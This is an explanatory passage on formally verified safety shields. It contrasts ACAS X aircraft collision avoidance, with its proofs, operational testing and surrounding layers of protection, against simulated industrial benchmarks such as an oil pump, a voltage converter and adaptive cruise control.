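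*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) applied probabilistic verification to tasks chosen with the ACAS X team. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) let the intruder maneuver independently, as the opponent does in a shield's worst-case game. They proved conditions under which the pilot always has a maneuver that avoids a near collision. They had to limit the intruder's acceleration in the proof, because an aircraft can't always escape a more agile one.

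### Industrial examples without a record of use

An industrial example takes its equations and limits from a real machine, but it counts as deployed only if its controller has run on one. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields only in simulation, though they describe their oil pump and voltage converter as industrial cases. Engineers may have tried other controllers on the original machines.

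The oil pump feeds a tank that supplies a machine. In the model, the machine's oil consumption repeats every 20 s with small random variations, and the pump must stay off for at least two seconds after it stops. The shield can account for this consumption pattern, as the hot-water tank's shield does for its valve rule. On a real machine, a leak or a change in the work cycle could change the pattern and invalidate the shield.

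The converter raises the voltage by storing energy in a coil and releasing it, with as little switching as possible. The simulated performance test lasts only 120 microseconds. A real controller would have to read the voltage, consult the shield and switch within a small fraction of that time, and the simulation doesn't test whether the electronics could do this.

Many cars have adaptive cruise control, but this doesn't show that the benchmark's shield would be safe on a real road. The benchmark models only two cars. If the car in front reverses fast enough, the shield makes the controlled car reverse too, and on a real road it could then hit a car behind it.

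Researchers at Aalborg have also applied Uppaal Stratego to floor heating and heat pumps. It is unclear whether any of the controllers ran in an occupied house, for how long or with what result, so these studies can't count as evidence from deployed systems. Jaeger and colleagues call learning a controller from a model "in-silico synthesis", a more precise term than "industrial".

Researchers compressed the tables of ACAS X, a deployed system, into neural networks that became an early benchmark for tools that verify such networks. A proof about one of these networks doesn't automatically apply to the original table, because compression can change the advice the system gives.

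### What surrounds the table in an aircraft

The score table is only one part of the ACAS Xa safety system. The shielded oil pump has little comparable protection around it.

| | ACAS Xa | Shielded oil pump |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic or demand in tests | encounter models built from recorded traffic | same model as in the design |
| Knowledge of the state | estimates from several sensors, with uncertainty | exact |
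| Who carries out the action | pilot | controller |
| Tests on the real system | scripted flights and nine months of operations | none reported |
| Outside approval | international standards and aviation authorities | none |
| Monitoring in service | automatic reports of advisories | none |

ACAS Xa is also the last of several layers of protection. Flight planners first assign aircraft to different routes and heights, and air traffic controllers then keep them apart. If two equipped aircraft still come too close, the system on one aircraft selects its maneuver first and signals the other not to climb or not to descend. Simulations of TCAS, which coordinates the same way, suggest it cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and 62 if both do and their pilots comply.

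The pilot can refuse a bad advisory, but human control doesn't always make a system safer. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the crew of one followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. Under current procedures, pilots give the advisory priority, and controllers stop giving instructions to keep aircraft apart once they know a pilot is responding to an advisory.

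Monitoring also continues after an aircraft enters service. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they advise a maneuver, and regulators and researchers use these reports to look for faults. Collisions are too rare to compare the two systems quickly. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours, or about one every nine years at 75 million flight hours a year. The most recent collision, between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025, happened even though TCAS worked as intended.
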